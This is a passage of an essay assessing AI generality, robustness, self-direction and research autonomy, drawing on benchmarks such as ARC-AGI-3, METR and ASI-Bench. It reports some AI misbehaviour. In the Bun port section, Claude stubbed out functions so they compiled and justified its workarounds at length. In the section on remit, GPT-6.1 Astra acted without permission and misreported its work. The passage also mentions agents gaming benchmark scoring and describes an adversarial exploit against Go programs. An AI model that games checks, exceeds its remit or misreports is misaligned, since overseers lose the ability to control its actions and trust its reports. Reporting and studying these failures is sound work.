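The objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because retaining earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task. OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products, and neither contains anything about the games. The human testers also remembered why they had made their last move. The known difference between these two runs is in memory, not in advice about how to play, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warning that Astra's record scores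 depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

It therefore makes most sense to attribute generality to the whole system, provided that its builders fixed the harness before they saw the problems and use the same one for other work. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other is closer to what a user of OpenAI's products gets. The makers of Strands Agents claim that their own harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. That claim needs more checking, because ARC Prize does not verify such scores by default and has itself released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying what people did.

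### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of AGI because the games are narrow in scope and format. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that can be reached. Real problems often lack both features. An experiment may give a different result when repeated, for no reason anyone can find, and the question it was meant to answer may turn out to be a bad one.

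The efficiency score also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition counts. It measures how much experience a system needs within a game, but not its prior training or how much computing it used. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Because prices fall, these figures are little guide to what machines can do in principle, but they do show that the system was more efficient than people only in the number of actions it took.

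Performance on physical tasks is much more uneven. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test that Artificial Analysis released in November 2026, in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, got 46.1 points out of 100. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, led with 71.0, partly by playing a toy piano.

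A person who could walk through a warehouse and play a toy piano could almost certainly put a shirt in a washing machine. For these models, the main obstacle was grasping. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they held it between the robot's palms. Nobody has reported how well people control the same robot by writing code, and they might struggle with grasping too. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from five of ten attempts to ten of ten, with no change to the model. Some of the unevenness in performance therefore comes from the connection between the model and the robot.

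### The Go programs

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but none is designed to exploit a particular player's weaknesses. Go programs have faced the harder test of play designed to exploit theirs. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, and later programs such as KataGo became even stronger.

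Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to escape. The strategy was simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and beat top programs without a computer's help during play. It also worked against programs it had not been developed to beat.

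Anyone who knew the trick could make KataGo repeat this blunder, even though the program had played millions of games and was far more skilled than its opponent. Top players also blunder occasionally, but being able to reproduce the mistake suggests a gap in what KataGo had learned. In the positions that normally come up, its judgments agree with the general rule for when a group is safe, but it had probably not learned the rule itself.

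KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training, which made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One used repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

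The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. No one can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so nobody knows what weaknesses such a search would find. But a champion who lost to the ring once would probably see what had happened and avoid it the next day, whereas KataGo's developers had to retrain it. Ordinary language models also do not change their weights between conversations, although a harness with a good memory might supply some of the missing ability to learn from mistakes.

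### Changing the wording and the conditions

A less hostile way to test robustness is to change something that should not matter in a problem the system can solve. Few studies of this kind test people on the same changes. Lewis and Mitchell did so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends their work on puzzles with shuffled alphabets. On simple letter puzzles, people still did well after the changes, while the GPT models' scores fell sharply. The difference was smaller on harder puzzles because both people and models did badly even on the original versions. In analogies between short stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models but not the people.

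This is evidence of a difference in robustness, but the models tested were GPT-4 and its predecessors, and the dispute about whether the shuffled puzzles also test counting still applies. Astra may not fail in the same way, but a high score on new games does not show what happens when someone rewords a familiar request.

An agent that works over many steps can be unreliable in several ways that an average success rate does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency (getting the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (coping with changes in wording, tools or surroundings), predictability (whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (which includes how bad the failures are).

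Suppose two agents each average 80% on a hundred tasks. The first always succeeds at the same eighty and fails the other twenty, while the second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs for eighty tasks, and the second for only about thirty-three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Users can also learn which twenty tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they can't tell from a task whether the second will fail. On ConceptARC-type puzzles, models solved most individual grids but seldom all ten for a rule, which resembles the second agent more than one would want.

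Rabanser and colleagues tested fourteen models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen considerably. Their study came out in February 2026, before Astra. They tested only agents, so the results can't show whether people, who also give different answers on different days, would be more reliable at the same tasks.

### Different errors, more errors and surprising errors

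The claim that machines "break in ways humans do not" can mean that they make different errors from humans, that they make more errors, or that users can't predict when the errors will happen.

The evidence clearly supports the claim that the errors are different from human ones. Few people would fall for the ring every time, or cross a warehouse without a mistake and then fail with every item of laundry. But different errors are not necessarily worse, and a colleague with unfamiliar weaknesses can even be useful, because two people who make the same mistakes will not catch each other's.

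Whether machines make more errors than people on unfamiliar problems depends on the task and the date, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that machines are more or less robust. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 results seemed to show that machines were far worse than people at learning unfamiliar games, but by September they showed that one system was better. Results in household robotics still suggest that machines are worse than people, though they lack a matched human baseline.

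Surprising errors are the most serious remaining problem for the defenders. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no range of easy questions that models up to GPT-4 could be relied on to answer correctly. People who checked the answers also often accepted wrong ones. We can usually guess what a person will find hard because we have spent our lives among people and share many of their difficulties, but nobody has that experience with a model released last month. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes Astra's ability to build symbolic models of its games, an approach he has long recommended, but he calls the robustness of that ability the key question, and the published scores do not settle it.

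An experiment could test much of the critics' case. Researchers would give new tasks to a system and to people with the relevant skills, with similar tools and memory, then repeat the tasks with altered wording, irrelevant details and faulty equipment. Beforehand, experienced users would predict which attempts would fail. If the changes reduced the system's performance no more than the people's, and users predicted its failures as well as they predicted the people's, the critics would be wrong about those tasks. If the system had the higher average but its failures still surprised users, the critics would be wrong about its ability but right about trust. A laboratory using such a system would have to check all of its work, including the parts that looked easy.

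## Whether a machine can direct itself

A system that handles unfamiliar problems well may still do nothing until someone gives it one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count this against current AI, saying that language models lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. They treat autonomous pursuit of goals as one of the original standards for AGI. But a system can direct itself in some respects and not in others.

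### Four grades of self-direction

| Grade | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a given goal unaided | A dishwasher finishes its programme without help | It follows a fixed sequence and cannot choose other steps |
| Choosing sub-goals | A driverless taxi selects its route and lanes, and when to brake | The passenger chooses the destination |
| Choosing which problems to pursue | A learning program selects which skill to practise next | It cannot change the rule by which it selects |
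| Revising what one values | A weapons engineer comes to think the work is wrong and retrains as a nurse | |

It is possible to meet a higher grade without fully meeting the lower ones. An elderly professor, for example, may be excellent at choosing problems but need help with every experiment. What a system does also depends partly on what people permit. A junior chemist who is allowed only to run the analyses on a list might be able to choose better ones, and the same could be true of a machine.

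### Where the goals come from

In Legg and Hutter's model, reward comes from the environment. The agent can choose sub-goals, for instance by spending eighty rounds exploring before it tries to earn much, but it cannot choose what counts as success. An agent that valued something other than the reward would usually earn less of it and score lower. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this definition as one of the original standards, but it requires only that an agent pursue goals well, and the agent gets no credit for choosing them.

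Researchers such as Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer have worked on agents that do choose their goals, which they call "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In a simulated world of coloured blocks, such an agent might work like this:

1. The program generates possible goals from the arrangements it can represent, such as "red block on blue block".
2. It selects one of them to practise.
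3. It acts. The network that chooses the actions receives the goal as an input along with the current scene, so a single network can learn to pursue many goals.
4. Another part of the program checks whether the result matches the goal and issues the reward, so no person has to keep score.
5. The network adjusts. It can also learn from failures. If the red block fell on the floor, the program can store the attempt as a successful example of putting the red block on the floor.

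In step 2, the agent often chooses a goal based on learning progress, meaning how much its success rate on that goal has changed recently. Suppose its success rate has stayed at 95% for stacking two blocks and at 0% for stacking ten, but has risen from 20% to 45% for stacking three. Stacking three shows the most progress, at 25 points, so the agent practises that. This rule steers it away from goals it has mastered and goals that are hopeless for now, and its choice changes as it improves.

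An agent that values learning progress chooses which problems to pursue, but only from those its designers made it able to represent. The designers also chose that value, and the agent has no means of revising it. Using a language model to propose goals in words widens the range a great deal, but the proposals draw on what people have written about what is worth doing.

People who tie agency to self-maintaining bodies, as Jaeger does, would say that none of these goals really belong to the program, because nothing is at stake for it, whereas a bacterium dies if it finds no food. Having something at stake explains how an organism can have goals that nobody gave it, but not why goals from another source would guide behaviour less well.

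### Would human goals pass?

Anyone who says that a machine's goals are not its own needs a test of ownership that people can pass. Requiring that a goal not come from outside would rule out people too, because evolution gave us a liking for sugar and a fear of heights, and upbringing supplied much of the rest, such as our views on which careers are respectable.

A goal can seemingly be an agent's own even if someone else instilled it on purpose. If a woman's parents raised her to be a violinist and at forty she loves playing, it would be strange to say that the goal is still theirs. A company trains its model to be helpful on purpose, whereas evolution intended nothing, but that difference alone doesn't seem to show that the model's goals aren't its own.

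A more plausible test is whether someone can notice that two of their goals conflict, weigh them, and give one up, wherever the goals came from. People pass this test only in part. Someone who decides to stop smoking, for example, may still smoke. People also revise their values by appealing to other values they already have. The weapons engineer gives up a career because of an existing concern for other people.

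A machine could in principle pass this test, but the test is hard to apply to language models. A model can easily write a moving passage about reconsidering its values, because its training data contain many such passages. Better evidence would be a lasting change in what the system chooses across many situations, for reasons that fit its other commitments. If a model's weights stay the same between conversations, any such change would have to be stored in the notes that its harness keeps.

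Chen and colleagues think much of this is irrelevant. Johnson reports their view that growing autonomy does not make a system more intelligent, although it does make responsible design and shared governance more urgent. An expert, for example, can be brilliant without ever raising a question of their own.

This is convincing about acting without being asked, but less so about the judgement that good initiative requires. If someone asked the silent expert which of ten problems was most worth a year's work, a poor answer would count against the expert's intelligence in the ordinary sense. A system could therefore have the judgement to choose problems well but no disposition to choose them unasked, or the reverse.

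### How METR measures unaided work

The best-known figures on unaided work come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at the number:

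1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates.
2. METR connects the model to a harness and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.
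3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. In METR's figures from May 2026, as Infobae reports them, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These two points determine the rest of the curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 70 minutes and even at 12 hours, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.5. The predicted success rate is therefore about 60% for a six-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour one.

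Following the curve in the other direction gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

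A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long a system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

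The human times are also for people new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, and the tasks are self-contained and most can be scored automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Why the recent values are uncertain

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, a tester needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. If the system completes nearly all the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond most of them, and one or two lucky or faulty results can change the estimate a lot. The uncertainty was already large for weaker models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a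 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also warn, in the rest of the title, that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

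The update also covered work that has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither test required a system to take the initiative, since METR set the task both times. The results therefore suggest a shortage of judgement, which Chen and colleagues cannot dismiss as irrelevant to intelligence. (OpenAI's own researchers likewise still think they are better than the models at choosing promising directions.)

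Success rates on real work are lower than the benchmark suggests. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, agents in OpenAI's research division now complete without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share is 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle, and that the gap is growing.

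Naam is right that nobody should read METR's number as a forecast for an ordinary office. But the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, and the company warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates the models' progress. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) avoided part of this problem by testing six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

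### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. In its 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any error is fatal, then the chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ. With 99% success per step, the chance over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But errors need not be fatal if the system can find and repair them:

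| Errors repaired | Effective success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A system that repairs nine errors in ten can complete tasks ten times as long, even though it is no better at any single step. This is one reason time horizons can grow quickly while models' basic skills improve gradually. People who argue that small errors must always ruin long tasks are assuming that nothing corrects them.

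The simple formula does not fit METR's results very well. At 99% per step, success falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after 69. The 50% horizon should therefore be about three times the 80% horizon, and this ratio is the same for any error rate. For Opus 4.6 it is about ten times. A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some contain a step that the system cannot do at all. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. More checking and more attempts help much less with a missing ability than with slips.

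### The Bun port

Error correction was central to a software project of May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Many of its bugs came from releasing memory too early, twice or never, and Rust's compiler rejects a large share of such mistakes before the program can run.

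Sumner chose the project and decided to translate everything at once, keeping the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then started on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, in loops that Sumner calls workflows. In a typical loop, one copy wrote the code, two others looked only for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies ran in separate conversations, without access to the first copy's reasoning.

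Within these loops, Claude pursued goals and chose sub-goals. For example, Sumner wanted to divide the program into about a hundred parts, but many of them depended on each other in circles. Claude worked out where the interdependent code should go and moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Claude then worked through part by part.

Some of Claude's sub-goals were bad. When it was told to get all the parts to compile, it replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing copies must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Earlier, several copies had disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions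 to forbid those commands.

Sumner monitored the work for most of the eleven days, reading the output and changing the loops when something went wrong. The project as a whole therefore did not run unaided, though many individual jobs did.

The port consisted of 6,778 saved sets of changes. If each had a 99% chance of being right and no mistakes were corrected, the chance that all were right would be less than one in 10²⁹. The port succeeded because its mistakes were easy to find. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language the port did not involve, so the same tests could check both versions. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

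The tests missed some regressions (things that had worked before and now did not). Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a check. Zig always ran the line, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version that users get, so the list stopped updating for users while the developers' version still worked.

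Sumner estimates that the port, which cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so outside evidence is useful. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that the new version is in everyday use.

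The case is good evidence that a closely supervised system can carry out a very large goal and choose many of the steps when a reliable test can identify its errors. It provides no evidence about choosing problems, because Sumner had wanted to get rid of these bugs for years and nobody left it to Claude to decide whether Bun needed a new language. Most research also has no equivalent of the million checks.

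### Autonomy and remit

A system's remit is what the people responsible for it have authorised it to do. Autonomy is different from staying within that remit. An accountant who completes a client's tax return without help and then moves money between the client's accounts without asking is very autonomous but exceeds the remit. A trainee who asks before making each entry has little autonomy but never exceeds the remit.

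OpenAI's decision of 28 September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra depended on this difference. Infobae reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes went ahead with tasks in tests without asking the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Neither fault is an inability to work unaided. Acting without permission can become more serious as that ability grows, because a system that can complete longer tasks can also do more unauthorised work before anyone notices. Inaccurate reports make the problem harder to correct, since a supervisor who relies on them will not look for what they leave out.

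A longer time horizon would not reveal either fault. METR's reviewers look for agents that game the scoring, but the horizon is a single number for how difficult a task the system can finish and does not separately measure whether the system asked first. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision held back one model but did not end the series.

Letting a system choose its own problems would give it broader authority, but that authority would still have limits. A scientist who is free to study anything, for example, still needs permission to use another laboratory's samples.

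## Criteria and tests for a research colleague

A laboratory wants more from a colleague than working unaided and keeping within a remit. Proposals for what would make an AI system a colleague mix criteria about how much it does without instructions, how good its work is, and who answers for the results. A researcher or a laboratory can meet some of these criteria and not others. A graduate student may work alone all summer and produce nothing useful. A statistician may give excellent advice but only when asked, and a contract laboratory may run a flawless assay for a paper that only its client has to defend.

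### What a colleague does that a tool does not

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes collaboration from assistance and autonomy. An assistant does bounded tasks, such as finding papers, while researchers control the direction. An autonomous system does longer stretches of work with less intervention. In collaboration, the machine's contributions help to shape the reasoning, the decisions and the course of the research. More autonomy therefore does not by itself turn a tool into a collaborator, since a system may spend a week carrying out somebody else's plan without influencing it. A system with little autonomy may still change the whole project, for example by pointing out in a single message that the control group is wrong.

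King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sets a stricter standard for what he calls an AI Scientist. It must use existing knowledge to form a question, then a hypothesis, then test the hypothesis by experiment and revise the knowledge it started from. If it can't complete every step of this loop, King considers it a tool. That is a reasonable definition of a machine that automates science, which is King's subject, but it is too strict for a colleague. Most laboratories divide these steps among several people, and a theorist who never runs an experiment is still a colleague of those who do.

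### Six levels of autonomy

King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. He does not assign systems to these levels, so the examples below are based on his separate descriptions of each system.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else | None named |
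| 1: Task | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result | AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures |
| 2: Workflow | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposing hypotheses | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly | Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a set question | Set the goal, the available actions and the limits | A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials |
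| 4: Research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | None named |
| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery | None exists |

King warns that the levels "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". A Level 3 system could make an important discovery, and a Level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work. People may also closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons. He therefore wants developers to report capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk separately from autonomy.

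Some other scales combine autonomy and ability, which King separates. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) ties each level of autonomy to a human standard: Level 3 systems resemble undergraduates or master's students, Level 4 systems approach PhD holders and professors, and Level 5 systems outperform people. Such a scale cannot classify a brilliant system that works under close supervision or a mediocre one that works alone.

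Level numbers also mean little without the name of the scale. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab at level 5, the top of its scale. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts The AI Scientist, a program that goes from an idea in machine learning to a finished paper, at level 2 out of 4, because people still have to judge whether its results are sound. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) puts the same program at level 4 out of 5, because its results feed into its next step. Even two people using the same scale may disagree. The survey's two coders agreed on the level of only five of the ten systems they both classified, although the second coder had read only the abstracts.

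A single level can also hide large differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, nine contributors rated how independently AI agents could do eleven kinds of work. The ratings reached level 4 out of 5 for operational work such as running experiments. They were around level 2, and never above 3, for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm.

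### Initiative, execution and judgement

Ding and colleagues divide autonomy into five questions:

- **Initiative:** who selects the problem or the next action?
- **Execution:** does the system run tools and experiments without approval for each step?
- **Judgement:** who decides whether a result is new and valid, and whether the evidence is sufficient?
- **Iteration:** does the system revise its hypotheses in response to results?
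- **Accountability:** do its makers disclose the records and human interventions that a checker would need?

The criteria separate judgement from initiative and execution because a system can automate research tasks without automating judgement. Suppose an agent has to find a better battery electrolyte. It picks 500 mixtures, tests them all and reports the winner, without considering that the winning reading may come from a faulty sensor. The agent chose and ran every experiment unaided, but someone else still has to judge whether the result can be trusted.

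The survey suggests this situation is common. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, nine fed their results back into their next step. In seven, an internal signal such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer determined that step. The makers of another claimed a loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform older than today's language-model agents, let a physical measurement determine the next experiment. An internal score can be a good guide, since in machine learning a better score on fresh data is often what the researcher wants. The sample is also mostly computational systems, so it is weak evidence about robotic laboratories. But outsiders have little reason to trust the judgement of a system that marks its own work.

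*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the same division in practice. The agents could debug code and manage demanding computing experiments, but they lacked the judgement to tell which criticisms to act on and what would make a compelling result. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark for the judgement expected of the head of a research group, explains why this lack of judgement limits autonomy as well as quality. A scientist who has to keep stepping in can supervise only a few projects. Writing a rule for every past mistake helps only up to a point, because models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows.

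Judgement is hard to test by asking experts whether a system's ideas look good. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, people carried out ideas from both sources, and high novelty ratings did not reliably predict how the ideas fared.

### As good as a student co-author

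Xiao-Liang Qi, a physicist at Stanford, proposes a more practical criterion in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026). He counts an AI system as a collaborator once its contribution to a real project is comparable to that of a student co-author, even if it is still clearly weaker than people in other ways. He calls this a new kind of Turing test, in which the machine has to help produce publishable knowledge instead of imitating conversation.

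Qi's criterion has the advantage of setting an ordinary standard. It does not require the system to make great discoveries or to reason as a student would. But one student co-author may contribute the central idea while another cleans the data. A program that cleaned the data as well as the second student would pass, although most people would call it a tool. Publication is also weak evidence of quality, since journals publish some work that is trivial or wrong.

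Elsewhere in the same article, Qi suggests a better test. A supervisor would evaluate an AI collaborator over time, like a graduate student, on how well it learns from feedback, how reliably it contributes and whether its judgements are useful in context. A data-cleaning program would soon fail. Qi thinks present systems are weak here because they need too much data and time to learn something new. He adds that their views on a given problem tend to be very similar. If so, a laboratory that consulted a hundred copies of one model might get little more than one opinion.

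### Who answers for the work

One party may do a piece of work, another decide what happens as a result and a third answer for it. Zheng and colleagues point out that an AI critic may find a serious flaw in an experiment without having the authority to stop it. A person may also have authority only in name. A scientist with eight hours to approve 200 machine-written reports, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each. Human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and overrule the system. Otherwise it is a formality, and the person may take the blame for something they could not control.

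*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) calls the highest of its five levels of AI use "research associate". At this level an agent runs its own experiments for hours or days, and the longest session reported lasted more than 20 hours. Despite the agent's title, the researcher is still responsible for setting the direction, verifying the results, making sure they are new and deciding what to publish.

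A machine can keep complete records and correct its mistakes, but it has no career or reputation to lose, so a person or institution has to answer for its work. It could still be a colleague, because supervisors answer for much of what their first-year students do, but someone must be able to check its work. Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues examined, code was available for 20, but the execution records or random-number settings needed to reproduce a run were available for only nine.

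### Withdrawing the instructions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, measure how much a system depends on guidance by giving it the same research project with different amounts of help. The benchmark has 60 projects in 11 fields, including astronomy, chemistry and medicine. In one project, the system receives recordings of a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface. It has to build a model of the pattern, predict a later state and extract some physical quantities. The data, required outputs and scoring are the same in all four versions:

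- **B1** supplies the equation that governs the pattern and a detailed numerical procedure for solving it.
- **B2** describes the kind of equation and mentions some suitable numerical methods, but leaves out the procedure.
- **B3** supplies only the goal, the data and the required outputs, so the system has to find its own method.
- **B4** is the same as B3 with distractions added, such as unrelated equations, mistaken hunches and chatter about sport.

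The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, nearly all of them three times. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| System | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra setting) in Codex | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code (one run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro in MiMo Code | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

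On average, removing the procedure lowered scores by about 22 points, and removing the method as well lowered them by only another 2.5. Distractions made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a system that can't carry out a method gains little from being told its name. Failures of execution can therefore hide whether the system would have chosen well.

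Systems also used 59% more text with partial guidance (B2) than in B1, and more than in B3, where they had no method to follow. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because naming a method commits the system to one approach but leaves it to reconstruct all the details.

The choice of harness changed the scores of only some models. Averaged over the four versions, MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 16.2 in its own company's harness and 23.3 in Claude Code, while Kimi K3 scored about 36 or 37 in the two harnesses it was tested in.

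Zhou and colleagues see the fall from B1 to B3 as evidence that current systems depend heavily on human guidance. But they give no scores for people, who would presumably also do worse without instructions, so we can't tell whether machines need more guidance than a graduate student would. The models they tested also predate Astra. Even in B3, a person has chosen the question and prepared a reference answer, so the benchmark tests whether a system can find and carry out a method, but not whether it can find a question worth asking.

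### Finding the laws of an invented world

The ASI-Bench projects come from existing scientific sources, so a model may have read about similar problems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, designed a test that prevents this kind of recall. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA keeps the details secret to keep them out of models' training data.

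The models work in a harness called Albert, which gives the same model different roles:

1. An Explorer makes first observations with between three and six simulated instruments.
2. A Theorist reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. A Director chooses which hypothesis to test next.
4. A Technician runs the experiment, and the work returns to the Theorist.

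When the record grows too long, a Chronicler condenses it. The process continues until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal relationships but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, in physics or in genetics. If each of the five worlds had exactly five rules or relationships to find, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25 and Gemini at most 16. ARIA published these results in June 2026 and reports that scores had risen considerably in the previous six months.

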